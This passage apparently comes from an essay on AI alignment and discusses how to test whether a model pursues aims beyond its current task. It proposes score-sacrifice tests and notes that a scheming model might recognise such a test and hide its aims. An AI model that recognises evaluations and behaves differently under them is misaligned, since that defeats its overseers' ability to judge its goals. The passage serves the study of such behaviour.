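Even consistent answers to questions about money the model will never receive would be weak evidence of its aims, because they don't show what it would give up during a real task to affect something afterwards. Working for a long time is also weak evidence. A model that works on a program for a whole day has a long task horizon and must plan ahead within the task, but it may be as indifferent to everything afterwards as BoMAI is to events outside the room.

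A more informative test would let an agent sacrifice some of its score on the current task for something that would help only in later, unrelated tasks. If it did so repeatedly without instruction, that would suggest aims beyond the episode. If it did not, it might be indifferent to later tasks, have missed the opportunity, or be a schemer that recognised the test. The last possibility is less likely if the test takes place before the model understands its situation. For a similar reason, Carlsmith suggests that developers learn to detect when that understanding appears and try to shape a model's goals before it does.
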